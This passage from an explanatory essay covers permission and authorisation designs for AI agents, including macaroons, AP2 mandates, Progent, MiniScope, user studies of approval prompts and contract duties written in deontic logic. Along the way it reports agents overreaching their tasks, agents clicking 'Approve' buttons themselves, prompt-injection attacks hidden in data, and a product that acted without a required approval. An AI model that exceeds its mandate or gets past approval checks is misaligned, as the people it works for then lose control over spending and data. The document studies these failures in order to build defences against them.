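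Shorter token lifetimes reduce the problem. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts 60 seconds. The sub-agent would have to keep requesting new tokens, and the server could refuse after a cancellation. The airline could instead check every token with the issuer, though this helps only if the issuer has recorded which tokens belong to the cancelled trip. Both methods require the issuer to be available. Chen and colleagues describe a supplier that gets an order from a manufacturer's agent it has never dealt with. The supplier can't call the manufacturer's systems before deciding. A revocation would reach it only after a delay, and Chen and colleagues want that delay to have a fixed maximum.

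### Narrowing without asking the issuer

Attenuation means that each holder of a credential can narrow it but never widen it. If Aₙ is the set of actions that the credential allows after n steps, and C is the set that satisfies a new restriction, then

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ ∩ C.

The new set can't contain anything that was missing from the old one.

Macaroons, a type of token that researchers at Google described in 2014, enforce this through their signatures. The airline chooses a secret key K and computes a signature for the token's identifier, σ₀ = H(K, id). H is a keyed hash function, which turns a key and a message into a short code that nobody can feasibly use to recover the key. To add a restriction c₁, the holder computes σ₁ = H(σ₀, c₁) and passes on the restriction with σ₁, but not σ₀. The next holder can add c₂ in the same way but can't remove c₁, because that would require σ₀. When the token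 comes back, the airline uses K to recompute the signatures and checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

In the travel example, the airline gives the client a macaroon for its account. The client adds "economy only, at most $500" and passes it to the travel agent, which adds the traveller's name and a Friday deadline before passing it to the sub-agent. If the sub-agent adds "at most $800", the $500 limit still applies.

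Macaroons avoid a problem with rich authorisation requests. When an agent asks for a narrower token, the authorisation server has to check whether the new request is narrower than the old one. Lodderstedt and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to compare them. Permission to write includes permission to read at some services but not at others, so each type of request needs its own rules. With a macaroon, the airline only has to check that every restriction holds.

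Attenuation doesn't stop several agents from overspending together. If the travel agent gives two sub-agents copies of a credential with a $500 limit, they can spend $1,000 between them. The travel agent could instead allot $300 to the flight and $200 to the hotel, but then the airline would refuse a $350 flight even if the hotel cost only $100. Macaroons can also require confirmation from another service, which could enforce the limit by keeping a shared total, but every purchase would then depend on that service.

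The airline can cancel every copy of a macaroon by rejecting its original identifier, but it may not know that the sub-agent's copy exists. Macaroons also work best with a single issuer, since whoever checks one needs the secret key or help from someone who has it. The client can't use one airline's macaroon at another airline.

### Limits that travel with a payment

Payment systems offer a more complete example of limits attached to a transaction. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The current version, 0.2, came out in April 2026, according to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*. Google donated the protocol that month to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in without passwords.

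AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses signed records called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Both can be "open", which means that they set limits for a future purchase, or "closed", which means that they approve a particular one. If the travel manager wants the agent to buy a ticket while she is away, the process works roughly like this:

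1. The agent drafts open mandates with her limits and sends them to a "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary software and not by a language model.
2. She reads the limits, confirms her identity and approves them. The signed mandates contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
3. The agent chooses a flight, and the airline signs the details of the order.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that order and presents them with the open ones.
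5. The airline checks that the order meets the limits in the checkout mandate. The company that supplies the payment credential, and the card network if there is one, check the payment mandate.

The $900 flight would fail at the last step. Whether the split purchase passes depends on which limit the travel manager signed. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes an amount range for each payment and a budget for the total. If the mandate lets the agent pay more than once and has only a range of up to $500, both the $490 flight and the $300 seat pass. A $500 budget would block the seat, but only if somebody has kept a record of the flight.

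Not every implementation keeps that record. Farigate, a product that checks agents' payments, records budget limits as evidence but does not yet enforce them, according to its documentation. The payments company Dakota reports how much of each limit an agent has used, for each payee and in total. It warns developers to check these figures before scheduling a payment. Otherwise the system may reject the payment days later, on its due date, and leave the payee unpaid, so a spending limit can also cause a breach of contract.

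AP2 normally lets an agent use an open mandate for only one purchase, which would also stop the extra seat. But the specification makes the shopping agent responsible for keeping to this limit, although it elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. A cautious payment company would keep its own record of which mandates an agent has already used.

The design also affects whether the airline can claim not to have known about the $500 limit. AP2 puts the limit in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies. The airline's payment processor sees it, but the airline may not. A court might have to decide whether the processor's knowledge counts as the airline's. But an airline that signs an order for an agent through AP2 would find it awkward to complain later that an agent made the booking.

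Eco compares AP2 with Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP), which mainly helps merchants recognise approved agents. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is closer to AP2 because it records what a user authorised. At the end of July, Lumar (2026), which tracks how ready websites are for agents, classed AP2 as in early pilots and had found no verified case of an outside company using it in production. The current version of AP2 also excludes delegation from one shopping agent to another, so it doesn't yet cover the travel agent's sub-agent.

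### Delegation as a contract

Some researchers want a delegation to resemble a contract, with terms that a system checks whenever the agent acts. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, start from the legal idea of delegating a duty, which involves the person who hands it over, the person who performs it and the person entitled to the performance. They distinguish six types of delegation to agents:

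- full, with no restrictions;
- scoped, for only some actions or resources;
- conditional, such as only from inside the company's network;
- depth-bounded, with a maximum number of onward delegations;
- temporal, with a time limit;
- group, which needs approval from several people.

The framework stores delegations as links in a graph, alongside the organisation's existing access rules, and doesn't change people's own permissions. An agent can use a resource only if it has an active session in the relevant part of the organisation and a chain of delegation connects it to a human who may use that resource. In the paper's example, Bob, who may view an engineering folder, delegates to an agent for an hour. The agent can open the folder while it has a session in the engineering area, and loses access when the hour ends or the session closes.

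This makes revocation much easier than with copied tokens. If the client removes its link to the travel agent, the sub-agent loses its connection to the client too, and the next check fails. But the framework assumes a central system that all the agents can reach. The travel firm could run one for its own agents, but the airline would have to connect to it or rely on a token that may be out of date.

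Ibrahim and Li want a delegation to define the purposes an agent may act for as well as the constraints on it. Their access model has types for agents, sessions, scopes and resources, but none for purposes. The firm could approximate a purpose by opening a session for each booking and making the calendars available only during that session. This would stop the agent from browsing calendars between bookings, but not from using what it had read during a booking to write the hotel pitch.

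*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines delegation as a series of decisions that transfer authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles, boundaries and intent. It argues that safeguards should depend on the task. A delegator can rely on automatic checks when the outcome is easy to verify, but people need to give feedback along the way when success is a matter of taste. Irreversible actions need stricter controls than reversible ones. By this reasoning, a machine can enforce the $500 limit, but a person should probably confirm a non-refundable ticket on a "convenient" flight.

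Tomašev and colleagues also worry that agents in a long chain may carry out any request that doesn't trigger a safety rule, without asking whether it makes sense. Small misunderstandings can then pass from one agent to the next. Suppose the client wants an employee in Boston for a noon meeting on Tuesday, and the travel agent tells its sub-agent only to book an economy flight to Boston on Tuesday for under $500. The sub-agent buys a $450 ticket on a flight that lands at 3 p.m. Every token in the chain is valid, and each one is narrower than the last, but nobody has passed on the reason for the trip. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous, and to question it or ask a human.

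### Where the standards stand

Rich authorisation requests and token exchange are both approved standards of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), but its documents on agents are mostly drafts. A draft expires after six months at most unless its authors renew it, and some never become standards. The current ones address many of the gaps described above:

- Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, would let software discover which fields a service accepts. At present, developers have to arrange this separately.
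- The IETF's *AI Agent Authorization* (2026), a July draft, puts a short program in the authorisation request, such as one that lets an agent add an item to a basket only if it costs 50 or less. The service runs the program when the agent acts.
- Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, observe that token exchange has no common rules for preserving and checking a chain of actors. They propose six ways to do it.
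- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, wants different kinds of token to represent actors consistently.
- The IETF's *AAP* (2026), another July draft, would make a revocation reach other organisations within a fixed period.

The drafts differ on how much of OAuth to keep. The IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026) applies OAuth and other existing standards to agents. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a separate protocol, although Hardt edited the OAuth 2.0 standard. A company that builds on one of these drafts now may have to rebuild its system later. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage, and its draft paper on agent identity sets no standard.

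In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts and leaders ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among priorities for AI security. One author co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, and the paper acknowledges that its recommendations could expand that company's market.

### Who fills in the fields, and what does a signature prove?

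A detailed credential works only if the service supports it. Under the rules for rich authorisation requests, an authorisation server must reject any type or field it doesn't recognise. If the travel firm includes a trip budget field that the airline hasn't defined, the firm gets an error instead of a token without the limit. This is safer than ignoring the field, but the firm may be tempted to go back to bookings.write, which the airline accepts.

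Even a field that both sides recognise can cause mistakes. AP2's documentation defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents, yet one of its examples gives 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. Another example uses cents, with a limit of 20000 on a $199 purchase. A developer who wanted a $500 limit but copied the wrong example could set it to $5 or $50,000.

Somebody must also choose the values of the limits. In AP2 the agent drafts them, so it may turn "keep it under $500" into a limit on each payment when the travel manager meant the whole trip. She can correct this on the trusted surface if she notices the difference. In other systems, the approval may not come from a person. Chen and colleagues warn that agents can click "Approve" buttons, and recommend methods that an agent can't imitate, such as a fingerprint scan.

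A signature shows that somebody approved certain limits, but those limits may not be the ones that person intended. If the travel manager types $1,000 instead of $500, the airline will have good evidence that the agent had authority to buy the $900 ticket, and the client can't reply that it had no way to set a limit. A mistake can therefore cost the client more than it would with bookings.write. Chen and colleagues want separate proof that the user approved the final details of an important purchase, such as the particular park and its $25 fee.

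A purpose is easy to write into a credential but hard to enforce. The travel firm could add a field with the words "only to find times for requested flights". The calendar service could check that the field was present, but it couldn't see what the agent did with the calendars afterwards. The field might still help the client as written evidence of its instructions.

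## How well do task-level permissions work, and who should set them?

A credential can include a $500 limit for one trip, but somebody has to write that limit and every other restriction the trip needs. A travel firm with 40 clients may handle hundreds of trips a week, so its staff can't write new permissions for each one. Researchers have looked for ways to derive permissions from the task. A system can calculate the smallest set of scopes that covers the agent's plan, check the details of each tool call against a rule, reuse the user's earlier approval, or use a small model to predict from the request which permissions the task needs.

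### The smallest set of scopes for a plan

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, start from the OAuth scopes that services already offer. Before acting, the agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make. Several scopes may allow the same call, as happens with 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations. MiniScope gives each scope a cost based on the number of operations it unlocks, and looks for the cheapest combination. If xᵥ is 1 when the system grants scope v and 0 otherwise, it minimises

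Σ cost(v) · xᵥ

while making sure that at least one granted scope allows each call in the plan.

Suppose the travel agent plans to email an itinerary. MiniScope chooses gmail.send over gmail.modify, which would also allow this but is broader. The user can then refuse, or allow it once, for the session, or always. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the system had to ask the user for permission on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the type of user.

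MiniScope's result depends on the agent's plan. If the agent plans to read everyone's calendar for a hotel pitch, MiniScope finds the smallest set of scopes that allows this and relies on the user to object. It also treats all calls within a scope alike, so it can't block the $900 flight while allowing the $480 one. And there may be more than one smallest set. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the smallest set is unique.

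### One booking, one rule

A price limit requires a system that looks inside the call. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe rules that name a tool and set conditions on its arguments, which are the values the agent fills in when it calls the tool. In a lightly simplified version of their notation, the travel contract might become:

```
allow book_flight when {
  traveller in ["employee-0417", "employee-0522"]
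  and cabin == "economy"
  and price <= 500
}
```

When the agent tries to book the $900 flight, Progent intercepts the call before it reaches the airline. It checks the call's actual values against the rules for book_flight, starting with rules that forbid calls and then moving to those that allow them. The traveller and cabin match, but the price exceeds the $500 limit. No rule allows the call, so Progent blocks it. It can then stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message. The researchers normally chose the error message, which includes the reason for the refusal and an instruction to try something else.

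The rule can check only the tool's arguments. If book_flight takes a flight number but no price, the firm must change the tool or look up the fare separately. The rule also doesn't keep a running total, so it would allow the $490 flight and then the $300 economy seat.

Progent can partly make up for this by changing its rules as the task proceeds. A language model writes the first set from the user's request and proposes updates when the agent learns something new. After the $490 booking, for instance, it could lower the limit to $10. A separate program, called a solver, compares the calls allowed by the new rules, A(P′), with those allowed by the old ones, A(P). If

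A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

the update only removes permissions and takes effect at once. Any other update needs approval. If the model learned that the cheap seats had sold out and proposed a limit of $900, the solver would notice that the new rules allow calls the old ones did not.

In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on ordinary tasks. About 6% of rule updates needed approval, and in the main test the system approved all of those automatically. When a careful human reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

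These results concern attacks, but much overreach begins with a vague request. The solver can't catch a mistake in the model's first reading of the request, because it has no earlier rule to compare it with. For example, the client might write "around $500" and the model might set the first limit at $600. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous task can produce rules that are too generous.

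### An approval with boundaries

Many products let a user click "Always allow" for a tool, which then covers every later use of it. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting such an approval to calls that resemble the one the user saw. Its system, ConLeash, describes a call by where its data comes from, where the data goes, whether the data is sensitive, and what the call does, such as reading or deleting. Values range from narrow to broad, so a single file is narrower than its folder, which is narrower than the whole disk. A new call needs no prompt if an earlier approval is at least as broad in all four respects.

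Suppose the travel manager lets the agent read one trip request and extends the approval to the whole folder. The agent can then read other requests there without asking. If it tries to delete one or read the payroll folder, she gets a new prompt.

The researchers replayed 50 real work sessions from six software developers, in which 291 of 1,435 tool calls went beyond an earlier approval. ConLeash flagged 278 of them, "Always allow" flagged none, and Claude Code's automatic mode, in which a model reviews the calls, flagged six. The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers labelled the calls using its definition of a boundary, while Claude Code's automatic mode looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves. ConLeash can't express a time limit such as "allow for today", and price isn't one of its four features.

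### Too much permission or too little

A system that derives permissions from a task can over-grant, by giving the agent a permission the task doesn't need, or under-grant, by withholding one the task does need. Suppose the travel agent has four permissions, weighted by risk: booking flights (3), emailing outsiders (3), reading calendars (2) and searching fares (1). The client wants an employee in Boston before her meeting starts. The agent needs to search fares, book a flight and check her calendar, but has no reason to email anyone.

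| Permissions granted | Risk weight removed | Excess left | Needed but missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0 of 9 (0%) | 3 | Nothing |
| Search, book, calendar | 3 of 9 (33%) | 0 | Nothing |
| Search and book | 5 of 9 (56%) | 0 | Calendar |
| None | 9 of 9 (100%) | 0 | All three |

The correct set of permissions removes only 33% of the risk weight. A system that also withholds access to the calendar removes 56%, but its agent may book a flight that lands after the meeting. A high removal score is therefore good only if the agent can still complete its tasks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that researchers should judge these systems on false denials and the burden on users, as well as on the attacks they prevent.

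*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measures both kinds of mistake. The test uses 600 written tasks from an invented company with six departments. Each task is labelled with the permissions it needs from a list of 15. Noyan introduced the tasks and the overall design earlier, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. The riskiest permissions, such as reading a database, have a weight of 3, and the others have a weight of 1 or 2. An agent with all 15 permissions has a total weight of 31.

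Noyan first limited each agent to the permissions of its department's role, which removed 27.9% of the weight. Noyan then trained a fairly small language model on 500 of the tasks to predict which permissions a task needs, and tested it on the other 100. The role limits and this classifier together removed 84.4% of the weight. The classifier alone removed 84.2%, so the role limits added only 0.2 percentage points, which came from two tasks where they took away a permission that the task needed.

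The classifier left an average weight of about 4.9 per task, of which only 0.53 was excess. But it withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the tasks, and in 23% when Noyan combined it with the role limits. Before the experiments, Noyan had decided that this rate must be below 10% for a company to realistically use a system to block actions. With only 100 test tasks, the classifier's true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 30%, but even 14% is above that limit.

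Noyan could change how confident the classifier had to be before it granted a permission, so that it wrongly granted fewer permissions but wrongly withheld more, or the reverse. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given only six examples, had a different balance of these two errors.

| Classifier | Confidence required for high, medium and low risk | Excess weight per task | Tasks missing a needed permission |
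|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.8 for all | 0.42 | 27% |
| Trained model | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.53 | 21% |
| Trained model | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.97 | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.91 | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 2.88 | 10% |

These thresholds contain a judgement about costs, and the formula given earlier for unnecessary tool calls applies to them too. A threshold of 0.8 treats a wrong grant as four times as bad as a wrong refusal, while a threshold of 0.4 treats it as only two-thirds as bad. (This assumes that the classifier's confidence is an accurate probability.)

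Noyan prefers to err towards refusal, since an attacker can't use a permission that the agent doesn't have. That makes sense for security, but a firm that has promised a seat on Monday can break its contract by granting the agent too few permissions. If a member of staff can add the missing permission within minutes, the client may never notice. At Noyan's error rate, though, staff at a firm with 100 requests a day would have to step in on about 21 of them.

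Noyan recommends dividing the broad permissions before investing in a stronger classifier. A third of the remaining excess risk came from database_read, a single label that covers both harmless and highly sensitive records. In the travel example, even a perfect classifier would grant bookings.write for every flight request, and the agent could still buy the $900 seat. Noyan also considered replacing the classifier's decision about external email with a fixed list, which reduced the share of tasks missing a permission from 21% to 18%.

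Noyan also tried to prevent risky combinations, for example by removing web access from most agents that could read a database. These rules never took effect when applied after the trained classifier. Without the classifier, they cut the risk weight in three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions. A rule that blocked an agent only when it tried to use both would have allowed those tasks, though Noyan has not tested one.

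All the tasks are synthetic and legitimate, so the results don't show how the classifier would handle a request written to mislead it. Its training data came from the same six departments as the test tasks, so it might do worse in an unfamiliar one.

### What products let people set

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 systems, most of them research proposals, that let users influence an agent's permissions. They looked for three qualities: little work for the user, rules with a formal basis, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. None fully achieved all three.

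The researchers tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that they had adopted little of this work. Four of them (Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex and ChatGPT's ordinary chat) interrupted the user to request approval at least sometimes. Products that offered an alternative usually had a model approve actions for the user. ChatGPT's chat requested approval for every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve an action in advance. They found no permission settings for ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser.

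Permission settings could also fail to work as labelled. Michael and Roesner set Claude's permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking, and its log marked the call as needing no approval. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. A travel firm that relied on such a setting when promising its client that a person would approve every draft could break the promise without knowing it.

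Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change their minds. The commercial agents did better at this but still had gaps. For example, once a user gave Claude Cowork access to a folder, they couldn't withdraw that access from the session, even weeks later. Companies may have changed these details since the summer.

Developers who build their own agents don't necessarily start with finer controls. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks for building agents and found that they let developers choose an agent's tools but did not, by default, check whether each call was authorised.

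### What happens when users write the rules?

Standing rules could avoid both constant prompts and an opaque reviewer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared these three approaches in a study of 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these. The other seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

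One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions automatically and referred the rest, including all seven cases of overreach, to the user. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

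| Design | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approves each action | 60% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| Model reviews and refers some actions | 54% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| User's standing rules | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

After adjustment for the actions and their order, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action, and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the first difference remains statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The time that standing rules saved compared with approving every action could also be due to chance.

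The rules had little effect because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, users approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically.

Broad categories explain some of this. "Spend money" covered both the airport ride the user had requested and the lounge pass nobody had mentioned, so neither "allow" nor "never" gave the right result for both. But every action in the private information category was overreach, and 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask" for it. They didn't know what the agent would attempt later, so it was reasonable to put off the decision.

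When the agent asked, people with standing rules approved 67% of the overreach actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action and 46% in the group with automated review. Part of the gap may come from selection, because people who chose "never" for a category got no prompts about it, which left more permissive users to answer. Selection can't explain the standing-rules group's lower overall blocking rate, which includes the actions that "never" rules stopped. People with standing rules may have assumed that anything reaching them had already passed a check, but the study did not ask for their reasons.

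Yan defined overreach by the assigned tasks, and a principal can always add to a task, so the study does not show that the agent acted without consent 148 times. If a real user reads "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" and clicks "Allow", the purchase is then within the mandate, even if the agent should not have suggested it. Consent is less clear for the 15 automatic actions, because a user who chose "allow" may not have wanted everything the rule covered.

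An approval also doesn't prove that a participant firmly wanted the action. In 56 cases, participants with standing rules answered "never" to an example of an overreach action before the simulation and later received a prompt about it. They approved the action in 24 of those cases. Some may have had a good reason to change their minds, while others may have clicked without much thought. The participants were also supervising an invented day, with none of their own money or private messages at risk.

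### Does a tired click enlarge the mandate?

Approval fatigue is the tendency to accept prompts without reading them after seeing too many. Of the 16 people in Li and colleagues' user study, only three said beforehand that they read such prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always allow" just to get rid of them. Michael and Roesner warn that products built around repeated prompts encourage this habit. Yan's experiment does not show it, since the group with the most prompts blocked the most overreach. But 18 prompts in a few minutes are a poor test of how people behave after months of daily use.

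Suppose the travel agent asks the client's travel manager to approve the $900 flight. It is her sixtieth prompt of the day, and she clicks "Allow" without reading it. Under American law, the firm's authority depends on what it could reasonably believe, so her private inattention doesn't necessarily matter. Courts in the United States and England generally hold people to documents they signed without reading, because the other side is entitled to rely on the signature. If the prompt said "$900 economy flight, $400 above your limit" and she had the power to agree to that for the client, her click probably extended the firm's authority to this flight.

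The firm's case is much weaker if the prompt said only "Allow the booking tool?", because she could not have agreed to a price she never saw. The firm will also struggle to argue that it reasonably took her click for a decision if its own records show that she approves every request in less than a second. The firm also chose how many prompts to send and how to word them. Courts might disagree about how much fatigue a business has to notice, so a firm would be unwise to rely on such a click for an expensive purchase.

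"Always allow" is still weaker evidence that the travel manager accepted a later booking, unless the screen offered a real choice of limits, such as "economy flights up to $1,000 for this employee". In the study by Li and colleagues, people chose a lasting approval in 46% of their decisions when the screen offered such limits, and in 13% when the approval covered the whole tool. Narrower options can therefore reduce prompts and leave better evidence of what the user accepted.

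### Who should write which rule?

The $500 limit is the same for every trip, so somebody who has read the contract can write it once, and neither a model nor a manager needs to work it out each time. Progent allows several layers of fixed rules in order of priority, for example from an organisation, a developer and a user. A rule written for a single task can't override any of them.

Progent checks a lower layer only if the higher one neither allows nor forbids the call. If the client's top-layer rule is "allow economy flights up to $500", Progent allows every such flight without checking a narrower rule for today's trip to Boston. The client should instead write the limit as "forbid flights above $500", so that lower layers can restrict the rest.

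A model is better suited to setting details that change with each task, such as the traveller and the date. Its mistakes do less harm if it can only narrow the fixed limits, although Noyan's results suggest that it will sometimes narrow them too far. When it does, somebody has to be available to restore the missing permission. Yan suggests that a system could reduce requests for permission by learning from repeated decisions. After a user has approved several messages to the same person, it might offer a rule allowing messages to that person, while still asking about new recipients.

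Requests to exceed a limit should go to the party the limit protects, so the agent should ask the travel manager, not the passenger, about the $300 upgrade. Only the airline can lift its ban on bots, so the firm should set the banned action to "never" until it has the airline's permission.

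## Which contract terms can be written as rules for an agent's behaviour?

A price limit is easy to turn into a rule because the request to buy a ticket includes the price. Many other promises depend on information that no single request contains. Suppose the travel firm and its client sign a new contract with five clauses, each of which needs a different kind of check.

| Clause | What a check needs | What software can do |
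|---|---|---|
| Each flight is in economy and costs at most $500. | The request | Block the purchase |
| Everything bought for one trip costs at most $600 in total, unless the travel manager approves more beforehand. | A record of earlier purchases and approvals | Block the purchase, if every purchase goes through the check |
| The firm uses staff calendars only to arrange travel. | Where the information goes afterwards | Block some kinds of misuse |
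| If an airline cancels a flight, the firm tells the travel manager within 24 hours. | The cancellation, the notice and a clock | Send a reminder, or the notice itself |
| The firm chooses flights with reasonable care. | A judgement about what a competent firm would do | Flag doubtful choices |

A rule that checks one call at a time is enough to enforce the first clause. It could also enforce the airline's ban on bots, if it can distinguish bookings sent to the airline's website from those made through the channel for travel agents.

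### A limit that depends on earlier events

To check the second clause, software needs a trace, which is a list of events in the order they happened. The test is again s + p ≤ L (the money already spent plus the new price must not exceed the limit), but L can now change. It starts at $600 and changes only when the travel manager approves a different total.

The two traces below contain the same three events in a different order.

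| Time | Compliant trace | Breaching trace |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Agent buys a $490 flight (490 ≤ 600) | Agent buys a $490 flight (490 ≤ 600) |
| 10:40 | Manager approves a total of $800 | Agent buys a $300 economy seat upgrade (790 > 600) |
| 11:00 | Agent buys the $300 upgrade (790 ≤ 800) | Manager approves a total of $800 |

The check blocks the upgrade in the second trace if it runs before each purchase. If it only reads the log on Friday, it can only report the breach afterwards. The manager's late approval might waive the client's complaint, but the clause required her approval beforehand.

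The firm also has to decide what counts as an approval. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for release outside the company, and accepts only "yes" or "no". The answer contains very little information, but it determines whether confidential data leaves the company, so the system must check that the source has authority to approve the release. In the travel example, an email from the passenger containing the word "approved" should not change L.

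Two agents buying at the same moment could each find enough money left and together overspend. Zhou and Zhang propose checking the remaining amount and reserving part of it in one indivisible step. Each purchase should also keep the same identifier when the agent retries after a timeout, so that the seller can recognise a repeated order. This works well for ordinary software, which sends the same request again. But a language model may respond to the timeout by choosing a different flight, which the seller would see as a new order.

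### Duties and deadlines

The fourth clause is harder because the firm breaks it by doing nothing. Deontic logic, the logic of duties, offers a way to write such clauses down. *Literature Review* (2019), a survey of how to express contracts in software, traces it to the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. His model has an operator O for obligation, so that O(a) means that a is obligatory. Prohibition and permission follow from it, with ¬ meaning "not":

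- F(a) = O(¬a): a is forbidden if there is a duty not to do it.
- P(a) = ¬O(¬a): a is permitted if there is no duty not to do it.

Under the new contract, the firm is forbidden to book business class and permitted to book on a Sunday. (Permission in this sense depends only on the contract and has nothing to do with what a token allows.)

The basic logic has no deadlines. It also can't record whose duty something is, according to *Knowledge Representation Concepts for Automated SLA Management*, which deals with promises about the quality of computer services. And it has trouble with duties that arise only after a violation, which logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations. Suppose the firm must report any overspending and must not send false reports. Let b mean that the firm overspends and n that it sends a report:

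1. The firm ought not to overspend: O(¬b).
2. It ought to be the case that if the firm doesn't overspend, it sends no report: O(¬b → ¬n).
3. If the firm overspends, it ought to send a report: b → O(n).
4. The firm overspends: b.

The first two statements imply O(¬n), a duty not to send the report, and the last two imply O(n), a duty to send it. The standard logic doesn't allow contradictory duties, so these statements are inconsistent under it, although a booking clerk could follow them. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle of this form in 1963.

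One remedy is to place the duties in time. *Governing Governance* (2017) describes the notation O(α < ρ < δ), which means that once α has happened, somebody must do ρ before δ. The overspending then comes first and the duty to report it begins afterwards. *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (2021) also identifies a debtor, who owes the duty, and a creditor, who is entitled to its performance. Its norms can include an ELSE branch for what follows a violation. With these parts, and an agreed remedy for lateness, the firm could write the fourth clause roughly like this:

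```
when      airline_cancels(flight)
debtor    travel_firm
creditor  client
must      notify(travel_manager, flight)
before    24 hours after the cancellation
else      must credit(client, $100)
          before 7 days after the missed deadline
```

| Time | Compliant trace | Breaching trace |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Airline cancels, so the duty begins | Airline cancels, so the duty begins |
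| Monday 15:00 | Firm notifies the manager, so the duty ends | Nothing happens |
| Tuesday 09:00 | Nothing is due | Deadline passes: breach. The duty to credit $100 begins |
| Thursday 12:00 | Nothing is due | Firm credits $100, so the second duty ends |

The credit on Thursday fulfils the second duty but doesn't undo the breach of the first. A careless programmer might write the clause as a choice between notifying the manager and paying $100. The firm in the second trace would then count as fully compliant, and an agent told to keep costs down might decide that some notices aren't worth sending. A contract can offer such a choice, but a lawyer would normally read this clause as a duty with a remedy.

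Linear temporal logic is a common language for rules about the order of events. It can describe what an agent does, but *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) uses a paradox about permissions and contrary-to-duty obligations to argue that it may be unsuitable for representing what the agent ought to do. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) suggests that full analysis of a contract might need a richer theory, but that detecting violations seems to require only a check of the trace.

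*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies this kind of logic to AI agents. Its system, ContrAgent, monitors the agent's tool calls and marks each contract as IDLE, ACTIVE or FAIL. If something triggers a duty, the contract stays ACTIVE as long as a later call could still fulfil the duty.

Linear temporal logic can express the order of events but not how much time passes between them. Unless the firm adds "24 hours have passed" to the trace as an event, a monitor of this kind could still show the duty as ACTIVE on Friday. The agent that booked the flight may also have finished its work weeks before the airline cancels, so the firm needs a separate program that keeps running.

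### Restrictions that follow the data

The third clause concerns what the firm does with information after obtaining it. An ordinary access check ends once the calendar service has answered the request. In 2004 Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu published a model of usage control, in which checks can continue while the data is being used. A decision can depend on facts about the user and the data, on acts the user must perform, and on outside conditions such as the time. Using the data can also change these facts, for example by increasing the count of records a user has opened.

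A simple form of usage control would be to open the calendars only while a booking is in progress. The calendar service could also require the agent to delete any copies when the session ends, but it cannot verify that the agent did so.

Information-flow control attaches the restriction to the data instead. Each item has a label, which might list the people and tools that may receive it, and anything computed from the item inherits the label. If the agent combines two items with permitted recipients R₁ and R₂, the result may go only to recipients on both lists:

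R = R₁ ∩ R₂.

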